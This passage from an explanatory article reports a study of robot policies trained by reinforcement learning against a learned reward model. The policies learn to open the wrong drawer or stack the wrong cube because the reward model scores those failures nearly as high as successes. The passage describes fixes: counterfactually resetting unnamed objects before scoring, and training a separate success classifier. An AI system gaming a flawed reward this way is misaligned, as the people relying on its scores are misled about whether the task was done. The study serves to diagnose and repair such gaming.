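The rule from the sycophancy study explains why both outcomes became more common. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average across all attempts was 0.32. Most attempts achieved very little, and training replaced them with higher-scoring ones, so wrong-drawer failures could become more common without outscoring successes.

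Luo and colleagues then applied the rule to a second task, stacking a red cube next to a decoy, and predicted that training would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. A developer can run the same check by scoring a few hundred attempts before training, but someone has to label the wrong-object failures, so the check works only for errors somebody has already thought of.

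Gentler optimisation only slowed the spread of the error, but changing the reward worked. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the simulator, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record. In the stacking arrangement where the error had spread, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

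This is a counterfactual edit made when the reward model scores an attempt, rather than during training. Luo and colleagues also recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object, which would be the robotic equivalent of perturbed pairs. They didn't retrain Robometer that way, but they did train a separate success classifier on labelled outcomes. Reinforcement learning against that classifier, starting from a second policy, raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. A repair can therefore hold up under optimisation when its training data covers the error, though this experiment didn't test errors outside that data.
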